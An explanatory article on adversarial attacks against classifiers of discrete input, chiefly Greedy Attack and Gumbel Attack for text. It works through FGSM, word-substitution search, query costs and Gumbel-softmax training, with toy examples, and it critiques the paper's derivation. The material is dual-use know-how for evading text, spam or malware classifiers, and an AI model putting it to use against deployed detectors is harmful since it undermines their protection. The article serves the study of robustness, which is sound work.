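# Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack: adversarial examples for discrete data

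## Why discrete inputs need their own attacks

Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack are methods for finding small changes to a text, or to any other input made of separate symbols, that cause a machine-learning classifier to give a wrong answer. Yang, Chen and colleagues published both methods in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2020, two years after a first preprint. They list spam, fraud and malware detection among the applications that need robust models, but all their experiments are on text.

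A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The classifiers here are neural networks, long formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network turns an input into a probability for each class and predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, L, which is large when the network gives the right class a low probability. It does this using the gradient, a list of slopes that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little.

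An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model err, even though the correct answer stays the same. The best-known examples are images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, makes the usual distinction between white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters, and black-box attacks, which don't. A white-box attacker can use the parameters to compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and each such run is a model evaluation, or query. Some black-box attacks need the class probabilities, while others need only the predicted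 label. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, also describe an indirect method, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it using gradients, and tries the resulting examples on the real target. This often works for image classifiers because of transfer, which is when an adversarial example made for one model also succeeds on another.

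### The attack on images

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is a white-box attack that needs only one gradient computation. Training takes the gradient with respect to the weights. FGSM holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, ∇L contains the slope of the loss at each pixel, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The attacker computes the slopes, keeps only their signs, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker can ignore the size of the slopes because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing every pixel by the full ε does the most damage.

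Take an image of four pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier that computes the score

z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ + 0.8

and answers "seven" if z is positive and "three" if it is negative. Its probability for "seven" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The image shows a seven, and its pixels give z = 0.2, a probability of 55%. With the loss log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the slope at each pixel is −0.45 times that pixel's weight.

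| Pixel | Value | Weight | Slope of the loss | Sign | New value (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | −0.90 | −1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −3 | 1.35 | +1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1 | −0.45 | −1 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −2 | 0.90 | +1 | 0.55 |

The new score is −0.2, the probability of "seven" drops to 45%, and the answer becomes "three". The score fell by 0.4, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values (0.05 × 8).

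Real images are far more vulnerable than this one because they have more pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with n pixels and an average weight size of m, the score moves by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to any one pixel stays at ε. If the average weight size stays at 2 and the image grows to 28 by 28 pixels, moving every pixel by one grey level out of 255 shifts the score by about 6. For a classifier this simple, FGSM finds the most damaging change that the limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

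Deep networks are not linear, so the slopes at the original image are only a local guide. The standard remedy is to take many short steps and compute the gradient afresh before each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇L(xᵗ)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the limit. In the example, three steps of 0.02 would move the first pixel from 0.50 to 0.44, and the projection would return it to 0.45. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) gives an early version that moves each pixel by one grey level at a time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call the procedure projected gradient descent and test how much its result depends on the starting point. For each of five images, they run it from 100,000 random points within the limit and find that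 the final losses cluster tightly. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will find much better solutions. This is an empirical claim about two image data sets, but it suggests why attackers of image models seldom need a more elaborate method than following the gradient.

### What changes with words and bytes

Every step above treats a pixel's brightness as a quantity that can change slightly, so 0.45 is a valid brightness and looks much like 0.50. Each part of a discrete input takes one value from a finite list, such as a list of words, characters or bytes. Each position in the input, such as one word of a review, is called a feature.

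A network still needs numbers as input. In the film-review classifier that Papernot and colleagues attacked, a dictionary of 10,000 frequent words, with one special entry for everything else, gives each word an integer key. A table then maps each key to a list of 128 numbers, the word's embedding. This lookup can also be written as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every word in the dictionary, with a 1 at the word in question and 0 everywhere else. With a dictionary of three words, (0, 1, 0) selects the second row of the table.

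FGSM fails on the integer keys because they are labels. If "good" has key 4,271, then 4,272 might be "harbour". Bytes are labels too, although they look more like quantities because they run from 0 to 255. In plain English text, byte 99 is c and byte 98 is b, so the smallest possible step turns "cat" into "bat". In *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018) give this as the reason gradient steps fail on raw bytes, which are "arbitrarily represented as scalars".

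Small perturbations also fail on one-hot vectors. Changing each entry of (0, 1, 0) by 0.05 gives a vector such as (0.05, 0.95, 0.05), which doesn't represent any word. The vector for any other word differs by 1 in two entries, so every pair of different words is √2 apart, and one-hot vectors carry no information about which words are similar. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) describes an attempt to use FGSM on text, which changed the classifier's prediction but made the text unreadable.

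The limit ε also loses its meaning. The largest change to any entry of the one-hot vectors is 1 whether the attacker replaces one word or every word, so a cap on that change cannot distinguish a light edit from a total rewrite. Yang and colleagues instead count the features in which a differs from x, written D(a, x), and let the attacker change at most k of them, where k is the budget. *TextHacker* (2022), which presents another attack on text classifiers, uses the same idea and defines the neighbourhood of a text as the set of all texts that differ from it in at most δ words.

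Limiting the number of changes to a text does not guarantee that it keeps its meaning. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of inserting the word "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If a sentiment classifier then reverses its prediction, the new prediction is correct and the altered sentence is not an adversarial example. Most attacks on text therefore add some check on meaning. In *TextHacker*, the candidate set (the values from which the attacker may choose a replacement) contains only a word's nearest synonyms, as measured by distance between embeddings. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), an evaluation of several attacks on text, describes further checks on parts of speech and on the similarity of whole sentences. All of these checks approximate a human reader's judgement. Programs need a different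 check, because changing one byte can stop a file from running.

### Stepping between words and snapping back

An attacker can apply the FGSM step to a word's embedding, because embeddings are lists of ordinary numbers and the model has a gradient with respect to them. The result almost never matches a real word, so the attacker replaces it with the nearest embedding that does. *Elephant in the Room* includes two attacks of this kind. Kreuk and colleagues did the same with bytes, and it worked against the detector they had trained. The method still has a weakness, which an example with two dimensions and three words is enough to show.

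Suppose "good" has the embedding (1.0, 1.0), "piano" (0.1, 0.9) and "bad" (0.0, 0.0), and the loss rises as both coordinates fall. FGSM moves from "good" to (1 − ε, 1 − ε). The distances from that point to the three words are as follows.

| Word | After a step of ε = 0.30 | After a step of ε = 0.45 | After a step of ε = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| piano | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
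| bad | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

With a step of 0.30, the nearest word is still "good", so the snap undoes the step. An attacker who snaps after every step of this size will never leave "good". With a step of 0.45, the snap lands on "piano", which is not the word the gradient pointed to. Of the three steps, only 0.60 reaches "bad".

The rule behind the table is short. Let w be the original embedding, η the step and v some other word's embedding. The stepped point w + η is nearer to w than to v when ‖η‖² < ‖w + η − v‖². Expanding the right-hand side and cancelling ‖η‖² leaves

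η·(v − w) < ½‖v − w‖²

The snap returns the original word when, for every other word v, the part of the step that points towards v is shorter than half the distance to v. Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove this in *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*. They study a privacy technique that adds random noise to a word's embedding and then snaps to the nearest word, but their proof holds for any step, whatever its origin.

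In their tests on 5,000 randomly chosen words in real embeddings, the snap almost always returned either the original word or one with little resemblance to it, and hardly ever one of the 100 nearest neighbours. Part of the reason is that a word's nearest neighbour is far away compared with the gaps between one neighbour and the next. A random step is also unlikely to point towards a given neighbour. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the step and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 for n = 300. At that angle, a step must be nearly nine times as long as the distance to the neighbour before it crosses the halfway line, and by then it has passed a great many other words. An attacker's step is not random, so these frequencies do not carry over directly, but the gradient need not point towards a word either.

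Putting off the snap until the end helps with the first problem, since two steps of 0.30 add up to 0.60 and reach "bad". But the attacker then spends the whole search at points that are not words, and the search can drift far from any real word. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) adjusted embeddings freely by gradient to excite a chosen neuron. The results had an average cosine of only 0.24 with the closest real word, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation, so snapping to that word is close to guessing. Snapping every position at once also tends to produce what *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) calls "word-salad outputs", because the method treats all words as equally worth changing.

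Papernot and colleagues instead looked, at a given position, for the dictionary word whose vector differed from the original word's, in each coordinate, in the direction that would lower the probability of the current class. This search ignores distance, so a step cannot be too short. They replaced one word after another this way until the prediction changed. On 2,000 reviews averaging 71 words, changing about 9 words per review made the model wrong every time.

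That result is weaker than it sounds, because the model had been trained on these same reviews and the attack could change any number of words. In one printed example, it replaced the opening "I" with "Excellent", which made the sentence ungrammatical. Papernot and colleagues leave grammar to future work. Yang and colleagues call the sign-matching method Projected FGSM. In their version, the attacker can change at most k words and picks the positions at random. They rate its success "Low", the lowest rating among the six methods they compare. A word in the right direction may be so far away that the slope at the starting point no longer describes how the model behaves at that word.

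### How many changes there are to try

An attacker could test every permitted change without using gradients. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k positions out of d, and each chosen position can take any value in the candidate set W′, so the attacker would have to test C(d, k) × |W′|ᵏ changes.

In their experiments, Yang and colleagues padded or cut film reviews to 400 words, and for Gumbel Attack they used the 500 most frequent words as candidate replacements. Changing one word gives 400 × 500 = 200,000 possibilities, which are tedious but feasible to test. Changing two words gives 79,800 pairs of positions and 250,000 pairs of replacements, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ combinations. Testing them all at a thousand model evaluations a second would take about 230 days for a single review. Changing five words gives about 2.6 × 10²⁴ combinations.

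A stricter candidate set shrinks the search, but not enough when several words change. With ten synonyms per word, the two-word search has about 8 million combinations and takes a little over two hours at the same speed, but the five-word search still has about 8 × 10¹⁵. Yang and colleagues split the problem into choosing the positions first and the replacements second, but they describe both parts as computationally intractable in general.

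So an attacker can try only a small fraction of the combinations and needs a principle for choosing which. One option is to search the discrete values directly. Greedy search makes the single change that looks best at each step and does not go back. Everything it tries is a real text, and it can work from the model's outputs alone. Guo and colleagues describe most earlier word-level and character-level attacks as building a restricted candidate set, then searching it greedily or with beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once. The drawback is the number of queries, which for Greedy Attack rises with the number of features and candidates. Greedy search can also miss two changes that work only in combination.

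The other approach is relaxation, which replaces the choice among discrete values with a weighted mixture of them so that gradients can be used. If word j has weight πⱼ and embedding e(j), the model receives the sum of πⱼe(j) over all the candidates. In the two-dimensional example, 70% "good" and 30% "bad" gives the point (0.7, 0.7), where the step of 0.30 ended. Snapping undid that step, but the mixture keeps it as a weight of 0.3 on "bad", which the next gradient step can increase.

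Relaxation requires gradients from at least one model whose internals the attacker can access, and its mixtures of words must eventually be converted into actual words. Even if a mixture fools the classifier, its most heavily weighted word may not. For example, if the original word is "good", a mixture of 70% "good" and 30% "bad" rounds back to "good". Gumbel Attack addresses this by training with random mixtures drawn from the Gumbel-softmax distribution, which can be close to a single word.

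## Greedy Attack: score every feature, then replace the best

In Greedy Attack, the attacker first chooses which words to change, then chooses their replacements. They swap one word at a time for a neutral filler and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. They then try replacement words only at the k places where it fell most. For a 400-word review with two changes and 500 candidate words, this takes 1,400 model evaluations, while trying every combination would take about 2 × 10¹⁰.

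### The two stages

Yang and colleagues write an input as x = (x₁, …, x_d), where each feature xᵢ is an entry in a dictionary W. They assume that one entry, the reference value w₀, contributes nothing to the classification. For text, they suggest using the padding that brings short reviews up to a fixed length. This assumption is an idealisation, because padding normally sits at one end of a text. A classifier is rarely trained on padding in the middle of a sentence, so it may react to the gap as well as to the missing word.

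For an altered input a, they define a success variable Ỹ:

Ỹ = 1 if argmax_y P_m(y | a) ≠ argmax_y P_m(y | x), and Ỹ = 0 otherwise

Here P_m(y | x) is the probability the model gives class y, and argmax picks the class with the highest probability. The definition compares two predictions and doesn't use the correct label. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the right answer, but turning a wrong prediction into a right one also counts as a success.

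The masking stage looks for the most damaging way to blank out up to k features, and the replacement stage fills the blanks:

Masking: x̂ = argmax of P(Ỹ = 1 | a, x) over a ∈ S₁(x, k)

Replacement: x̃ = argmax of P(Ỹ = 1 | a, x) over a ∈ S₂(x̂, x)

The two sets list the inputs that the attacker may consider at each stage:

S₁(x, k) = {a ∈ Wᵈ : aᵢ ∈ {xᵢ, w₀} for every i, and D(a, x) ≤ k}

S₂(x̂, x) = {a ∈ Wᵈ : aᵢ = xᵢ where x̂ᵢ = xᵢ, and aᵢ ∈ W′ elsewhere}

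As before, D(a, x) counts the features in which a and x differ, and W′ is the candidate set. For the review "loved this film" and k = 1, S₁ contains the review itself and the three versions with one word masked. If masking "loved" does the most damage, S₂ contains one review for each candidate, with that candidate in place of "loved".

Solving either stage exactly is still out of reach for larger budgets, so Greedy Attack approximates both by testing features one at a time.

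### A score with more than two values

Taken literally, the definition of Ỹ would make the attack useless on most texts. A fixed classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so P(Ỹ = 1 | a, x) is either 0 or 1. Masking one word in a long review seldom changes the prediction, so nearly every word would score 0 and the attacker could not rank them.

The obvious repair is to use one minus the probability of the original class c:

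score(a) = 1 − P_m(c | a)

This is what P(Ỹ = 1) would be if the classifier sampled its answer from its output probabilities instead of always giving the most likely class. Yang and colleagues do not state the substitution explicitly, but one of them, Chen, says in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Interpretability and Robustness of Machine Learning Models* (2019), that both attacks assume access to the output probabilities. Greedy Attack is therefore a black-box attack that needs more than the predicted label.

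With two classes, the prediction changes once the score passes 0.5. With ten classes, the score must also pass 0.5, but that may not be enough, because the original class can still be the most likely with a probability of 30%.

### Algorithm 1 on a five-word review

The inputs to the algorithm are the model, the text x, the budget k and the candidate set W′. It has three steps:

1. For each position i from 1 to d, make the text x(i), which is x with feature i replaced by w₀. Run the model on it and record the score.
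2. Keep the k positions with the highest scores and call them i₁, …, i_k.
3. For each of these positions in turn, run the model with every candidate from W′ in that position, and write the highest-scoring candidate into x.

The algorithm returns the modified x. It does not stop early, so it processes all k positions even if the first replacement already changes the prediction. It also puts a candidate into every chosen position, even if that candidate scores no higher than the original word.

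As an invented example, a classifier reads the review "loved this funny little film". It gives each word a weight, adds the weights, and subtracts 0.6 to get z. Padding has weight 0. The probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The full review has z = 1.5 and a probability of 82%, so its score is 0.18. With k = 2, step 1 gives these results.

| Masked word | Weight | z after masking | Probability of "positive" | Score |
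|---|---|---|---|---|
| loved | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| this | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| funny | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| little | −0.3 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| film | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Step 2 selects "loved" and "funny". The prediction stays the same for all five masked reviews, so the 0-or-1 version of the score would have been zero for each.

Up to this point, Greedy Attack matches Delete-1 Score, an older method that Li and colleagues published in 2016 and Yang and colleagues use for comparison. Delete-1 Score ranks words by how much masking each one lowers the predicted probability. That drop is the original probability minus the masked one, and the score above is 1 minus the masked one, so the two rankings are identical. Delete-1 Score then leaves the top k words masked, while Greedy Attack searches for replacements.

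Suppose each selected word has three candidates. For "loved" they are "adored" (weight 0.6), "enjoyed" (0.9) and "liked" (0.3). For "funny" they are "amusing" (0.4), "comical" (−0.1) and "witty" (0.7). A human reader would still find the review favourable with any of these. Before scoring the candidates for one selected word, the attacker has to decide what the other should be during the scoring.

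### What stands in the other position

In step 3, x(i→w) is the text with candidate w in position i. In the 2018 preprint, Yang and colleagues specify that the remaining features stay as they are in x̂, the masked text, so "loved" is blank while the attacker scores candidates for "funny". The journal version omits this explanation and gives no other. Its algorithm writes each winning candidate into x before moving to the next position, which suggests that the attacker scores the second replacement with the first already in place. The preprint's algorithm has the same line.

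The table shows the scores under both readings. In the "in place" column, the attacker scores the candidates for "loved" with "funny" still in the review, then scores those for "funny" after "liked" has replaced "loved".

| Position | Candidate | Score, other word in place | Score, other word masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| loved | adored | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| loved | enjoyed | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| loved | liked | 0.40 | 0.62 |
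| funny | amusing | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| funny | comical | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| funny | witty | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Both readings produce "liked this comical little film", which the classifier gives a 35% chance of being positive, so the prediction changes to "negative" and the attack succeeds. The readings must agree here because the classifier only adds weights. Changing the word in one position shifts the scores of all the candidates for the other position in the same direction, without changing their order.

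Real networks respond to combinations of words, so the readings can give different results. Suppose the classifier also adds 1.0 to z whenever "liked" and "comical" occur together. With "liked" in place, the score of "comical" drops from 0.65 to 0.40, so the attacker chooses "amusing" instead. The classifier gives the result, "liked this amusing little film", a 48% chance of being positive, and the attack still succeeds. If "loved" is masked, the attacker never tests "liked" and "comical" together and still chooses "comical". The classifier gives that review a 60% chance of being positive, so the attack fails even though the chosen replacements scored 0.62 and 0.71.

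Scoring in place helps at the last step, where every score belongs to a complete text that the attacker could use. It is not always better overall, because the attacker chose "liked" while "funny" was still in the review and cannot revise that choice. Scoring against masks lets the attacker run all the candidates for all positions in one batch, because no score depends on an earlier choice. They then need one more evaluation to find out whether the finished text works.

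In a third possible reading, x(i→w) is the original text with one feature replaced, just as x(i) is the original text with one feature masked. In the example with the extra term, the attacker would then score the candidates for "funny" next to "loved", choose "comical", and fail in the same way. All three readings describe the same attack when k = 1, so the ambiguity matters only for results with two or more changes. The preprint links to code for its main results, and only that code can show which version Yang and colleagues ran.

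### Where the candidates come from

In the preprint, every method that replaces words chooses replacements from the same 500 frequent words. For the journal version, Yang and colleagues gave Greedy Attack a stricter rule on word-based models to preserve the sentence's meaning. They used GloVe, which learns an embedding for each word from a large body of text, and allowed only candidates whose embedding is within a distance of 0.5 from the original word's. Chen instead describes the limit as the closest 5% of the distances between pairs of words. For the character-based model, the candidates are all 69 characters in its alphabet.

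Words that are close together in GloVe do not always have similar meanings. In one printed example, "amusing" replaces "entertaining" and the meaning barely changes. In another, "unconvincing" replaces "fantastic" in a remark about a film's cast, which reverses the sentence's meaning. Yang and colleagues mention adjusted embeddings as a possible improvement.

The stricter rule also weakens the case for choosing positions by masking. In a classifier that only adds weights, replacing a word changes z by the new word's weight minus the old word's weight. If every position has the same candidates, the most damaging new word is the same everywhere, and the best positions to change are those whose old words have the largest weights. Masking finds exactly those positions, so the two-stage attack finds the best possible replacements for this classifier.

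That argument fails once each word has its own candidates. Suppose "little" had a near-synonym, "slight", with a weight of −2.5. Replacing "little" with "slight" would lower z by 2.2, twice as much as replacing "loved" with "liked", and would be enough to change the prediction. Greedy Attack would never test this replacement, because "little" has the lowest score in the masking stage. Masking measures how much the current word supports the prediction, but replacing a word may lower z far more than masking it does.

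### Does the derivation hold?

Yang and colleagues present Algorithm 1 as the result of maximising a lower bound on the chance of success. They first replace the choice of positions with k independent random draws, each of which picks position i with probability pᵢ. The attacker masks every position drawn, which may be fewer than k because the same position can be drawn more than once. The preprint requires exactly k, which independent draws cannot guarantee. They then look for the probabilities that give the highest average chance of success.

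Let fᵢ be the chance of success when the attacker masks feature i alone, and suppose that the first draw picks i. If all the other draws pick i as well, the chance of success is fᵢ, so the best arrangement of the other draws must do at least as well. Averaging over the first draw gives the bound:

best average chance of success ≥ max over p of Σ pᵢfᵢ

The right-hand side is an average of the fᵢ weighted by the pᵢ, so it is largest when all the weight is on the largest fᵢ. In the journal version, Yang and colleagues mistakenly state that it is largest when each pᵢ is proportional to fᵢ. For two features with f = (0.9, 0.1), proportional probabilities give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while putting all the weight on the first feature gives 0.90.

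The mistake doesn't affect the ranking, because Algorithm 1 uses only the order of the features, and probabilities proportional to fᵢ put them in the same order as the fᵢ. But the correct solution puts all its weight on one feature, so it doesn't rank the others.

An earlier step also needs care, because it lets the later draws depend on the first, although the problem defines them as independent. Suppose k = 2, and masking either of two features changes the prediction but masking both changes it back. With p = (0.5, 0.5), the sum Σ pᵢfᵢ is 1, but independent draws pick different features half the time, so the chance of success is 0.5. The bound still holds at its maximum, because an attacker who puts all the probability on the best feature will draw it every time.

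The only guarantee left is that, for any classifier, an attacker who may mask up to k features can do at least as well as one who masks only the single best feature, since the attacker can mask that feature and stop. This justifies the choice of position when k = 1. For larger k, taking the top k positions is a rule of thumb and can miss features that matter only jointly. The masking stage is also not fully greedy, because the attacker does not rescore the remaining features after choosing one. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that a greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value for some text classifiers, but such proofs normally rely on that rescoring.

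For the replacement stage, Yang and colleagues use a similar argument, with the same mistake about proportional probabilities. The bound is also less certain to hold. In the masking stage, the other draws could pick the feature already chosen, leaving the rest unchanged. In the replacement stage, every selected position must receive a word from W′. A score obtained with a mask or an original word in the other position may therefore be higher than that of any finished text. In the example, "liked" scores 0.62 next to a blank, but if "witty" were the only candidate for "funny", the finished review would score 0.45. The bound requires W′ to include whatever is in the other positions during scoring.

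The preprint more accurately describes the single-feature scores as an approximation. However, its formulas for the masking stage rank features by 1 − P(Ỹ = 1 | x(i)), which, read literally, favors the features whose masking is least likely to change the prediction. In the five-word review, it would select "little" and "film". Yang and colleagues may have meant the probability of the original class, for which "one minus" would be correct. But their formula for the replacement stage uses P(Ỹ = 1) without the "one minus", so the two formulas cannot both be right under one meaning of Ỹ. The journal version removes the "one minus" from the masking stage, which makes its formulas agree with the aim of the attack.

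### What an attack costs

The masking stage takes one model evaluation for each of the d features. The replacement stage takes one for each candidate at each of the k selected positions. The total is

d + k·|W′|

which is 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 for the short review. With 400 words, two changes and 500 candidates, it is 400 + 1,000 = 1,400. The count leaves out the evaluation of the original text, which the attacker needs in order to know the original class.

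At a thousand evaluations a second, that takes 1.4 seconds, while an exhaustive search would take 230 days. Each further change adds 500 evaluations, so five changes require 2,900.

Much of Greedy Attack's saving comes from using masks to choose positions. It scores each position with one masked text instead of 500 altered ones, so a single replacement takes 900 evaluations, against 200,000 for an exhaustive search. Rescoring after each choice would add few evaluations by comparison. With two changes, it would add 399 to the masking stage, for a total of 1,799.

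Testing candidate replacements usually accounts for most of the model evaluations. The layer sizes and parameter count that Yang and colleagues report for their film-review classifier imply a dictionary of 5,000 words. If Chen's 5% rule applies to pairs from that dictionary, a word has about 250 candidates on average, and changing two words takes about 900 evaluations. For the character-based model, scoring takes one evaluation per character in the text, and five changes add 345 more.

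An attacker altering one text can easily run 1,400 evaluations, unless the model's owner limits or charges for queries. But attacking all 25,000 reviews in the film-review test set would take 35 million evaluations, because the attacker has to score every review from scratch.

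## Gumbel Attack: train a network to choose the changes

In Gumbel Attack, the attacker first trains two neural networks on a collection of texts, one to pick the positions to change and one to pick the replacements. Attacking a new text then takes one pass through each network and no evaluations of the attacked model, while Greedy Attack needs about 1,400 evaluations for each film review. Yang and colleagues assume that the new texts come from the same source as the training texts. There is no reason to expect networks trained on film reviews to pick good changes in news stories.

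Training requires gradients, but choosing one word among many doesn't provide a useful gradient. If a network gives "good" a probability of 70% and "bad" 30%, an attacker who takes the likelier word picks "good", and still picks it if the 30% rises slightly. Gumbel Attack avoids this problem by making random choices in a way that has a smooth approximation.

### Choosing at random by adding noise

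Suppose the attacker wants to draw one of three values with probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). In the Gumbel-max trick, they draw a separate random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each value and turn it into Gumbel noise:

Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

They add Gᵢ to log pᵢ and take the value with the largest total. Value i wins with probability exactly pᵢ.

To see why, write Eᵢ = −log uᵢ. Eᵢ has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that happens once per minute on average and is equally likely at every moment. The noisy score is log pᵢ + Gᵢ = −log(Eᵢ/pᵢ), so the value with the largest score has the smallest Eᵢ/pᵢ. Dividing the waiting time by pᵢ gives the waiting time for an event that happens pᵢ times per minute. The largest score therefore goes to the value whose event happens first, and the probability of being first is that value's share of the total rate. In *The Concrete Distribution*,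 Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) mention this link to waiting times and trace the trick back to a 1959 book by R. Duncan Luce on individual choice.

The table shows one draw, with noise (0.1, 1.5, 0.3). The last two columns belong to the smooth version described below.

| Value | p | log p | Noise | Noisy score | Weight at τ = 0.5 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.36 | 0.1 | −0.26 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
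| 2 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 1.5 | −0.11 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.3 | −2.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The second value wins this draw because its noise is large. Over many draws it would win one time in five.

The trick is useful for training because the noise does not depend on the probabilities p. Once the attacker has drawn the noise, the noisy scores change smoothly with p. Only the last step, taking the largest score, is not smooth.

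### Temperature

Maddison and colleagues replaced that last step with a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, had the same idea independently in the same month. The weight of value i is

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

where τ is the temperature. The resulting distribution has two names, Concrete and Gumbel-softmax. The softmax keeps the scores in order, so value i has the largest weight with probability pᵢ at every temperature. Lowering τ brings the weights closer to a single choice, and raising it evens them out. With the noise in the table, τ = 10 gives about (0.35, 0.36, 0.29).

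A very low temperature comes closest to a real choice, but it makes the gradients erratic. The slope of yᵢ with respect to log pᵢ is yᵢ(1 − yᵢ)/τ. For the second value in the table, this is 0.49 at τ = 0.5 and 1.5 at τ = 0.1, but only 0.00004 at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.01, most draws give a slope near zero, but a near tie between two values can give a slope of 25. Jang and colleagues usually start at a high temperature and lower it during training. Yang and colleagues keep it at 0.5 in all their experiments.

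### The network that picks positions

Yang and colleagues call the first network the identifier. For a text x with d positions, it outputs d probabilities that add up to 1, written p_α(x), where α stands for the network's weights. During training, the attacker makes k relaxed choices C¹, …, Cᵏ from these probabilities, each with fresh noise, and keeps the largest weight that each position receives:

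Uᵢ = max(Cᵢ¹, …, Cᵢᵏ)

Uᵢ is how much the attacker masks position i. The model receives the embedding (1 − Uᵢ)·xᵢ + Uᵢ·w₀ at that position, where xᵢ and w₀ now stand for the embeddings of the original word and the reference value.

In an example with a three-word text, k = 2 and τ = 0.5, the first choice has the weights in the table, (0.42, 0.57, 0.01). If the second choice has noise (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), its weights are (0.97, 0.02, 0.01). The elementwise maximum is U = (0.97, 0.57, 0.01), so the first word is almost fully masked, the second is a little more than half masked, and the third is barely masked.

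The identifier's training objective is

maximise over α: (1/|D|) Σ log f(U ⊙ x), summed over the training texts x in D

Here U ⊙ x is the partly masked text, and f is the chance that the attack succeeds. As in Greedy Attack, the objective works if f is one minus the probability of the original class.

Without the logarithm, the identifier would learn very little from texts that the model classifies confidently, which are the hardest to attack. With two classes, let z be the model's score for the original class and P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) the probability of that class. When P is 99%, the slope of f with respect to z is −P(1 − P), or about −0.01, while the slope of log f is −P, or −0.99.

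### The network that picks replacements

The second network, the perturber, assigns a probability to every word in the candidate set W′ at every position. Its output is q_θ(x), where θ denotes the network's weights. With 400 positions and 500 candidates, this output is a table of 200,000 numbers for each film review.

The attacker trains the perturber after the identifier. For each text, they take the k positions that the identifier ranks highest and make a relaxed choice Vⁱ from the perturber's probabilities at each of them. The model receives the weighted sum of the candidates' embeddings, Σⱼ Vⱼⁱ·wⱼ, at those positions and the original embeddings elsewhere. If V ⊙ x is the resulting text, the objective is

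maximise over θ: (1/|D|) Σ log f(V ⊙ x), summed over the training texts x in D

All k positions hold mixtures of candidates at once, so the objective depends on the replacements' combined effect. The perturber can in principle learn that "liked" and "comical" together mislead the classifier in the earlier example, a combination that Greedy Attack can miss.

### Architecture and Algorithm 2

Both networks have the same design. It begins with an embedding layer and a convolutional layer, which applies the same small formulas, called filters, to every three neighbouring words. This first convolutional layer has 100 filters. Its output then goes down two paths:

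- The local path has two more convolutional layers of 50 filters each and keeps a separate result for every position.
- The global path keeps only the highest value of each filter anywhere in the text, then passes these values through an ordinary layer with 100 outputs.

The network attaches the global result to the local result at each position. Another convolutional layer of 50 filters combines them, and an output layer then treats each position separately. Each layer that spans three neighbouring words extends the local path's range by one word on each side, so after four such layers it covers nine words. The global path is needed because a word's importance can depend on the rest of the review. For example, "funny" may matter much more in a short, lukewarm review than in one full of praise.

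Algorithm 2 describes the whole attack:

1. Train the identifier on the texts in D.
2. Train the perturber on D, using the identifier's choice of positions.
3. For each new text, run the identifier and keep the k positions with the highest probabilities.
4. In each of these positions, put the candidate to which the perturber gives the highest probability.

Steps 3 and 4 use no noise, so the same text always receives the same changes. They also give the attacker no feedback, so checking whether an altered text fools the model takes one evaluation.

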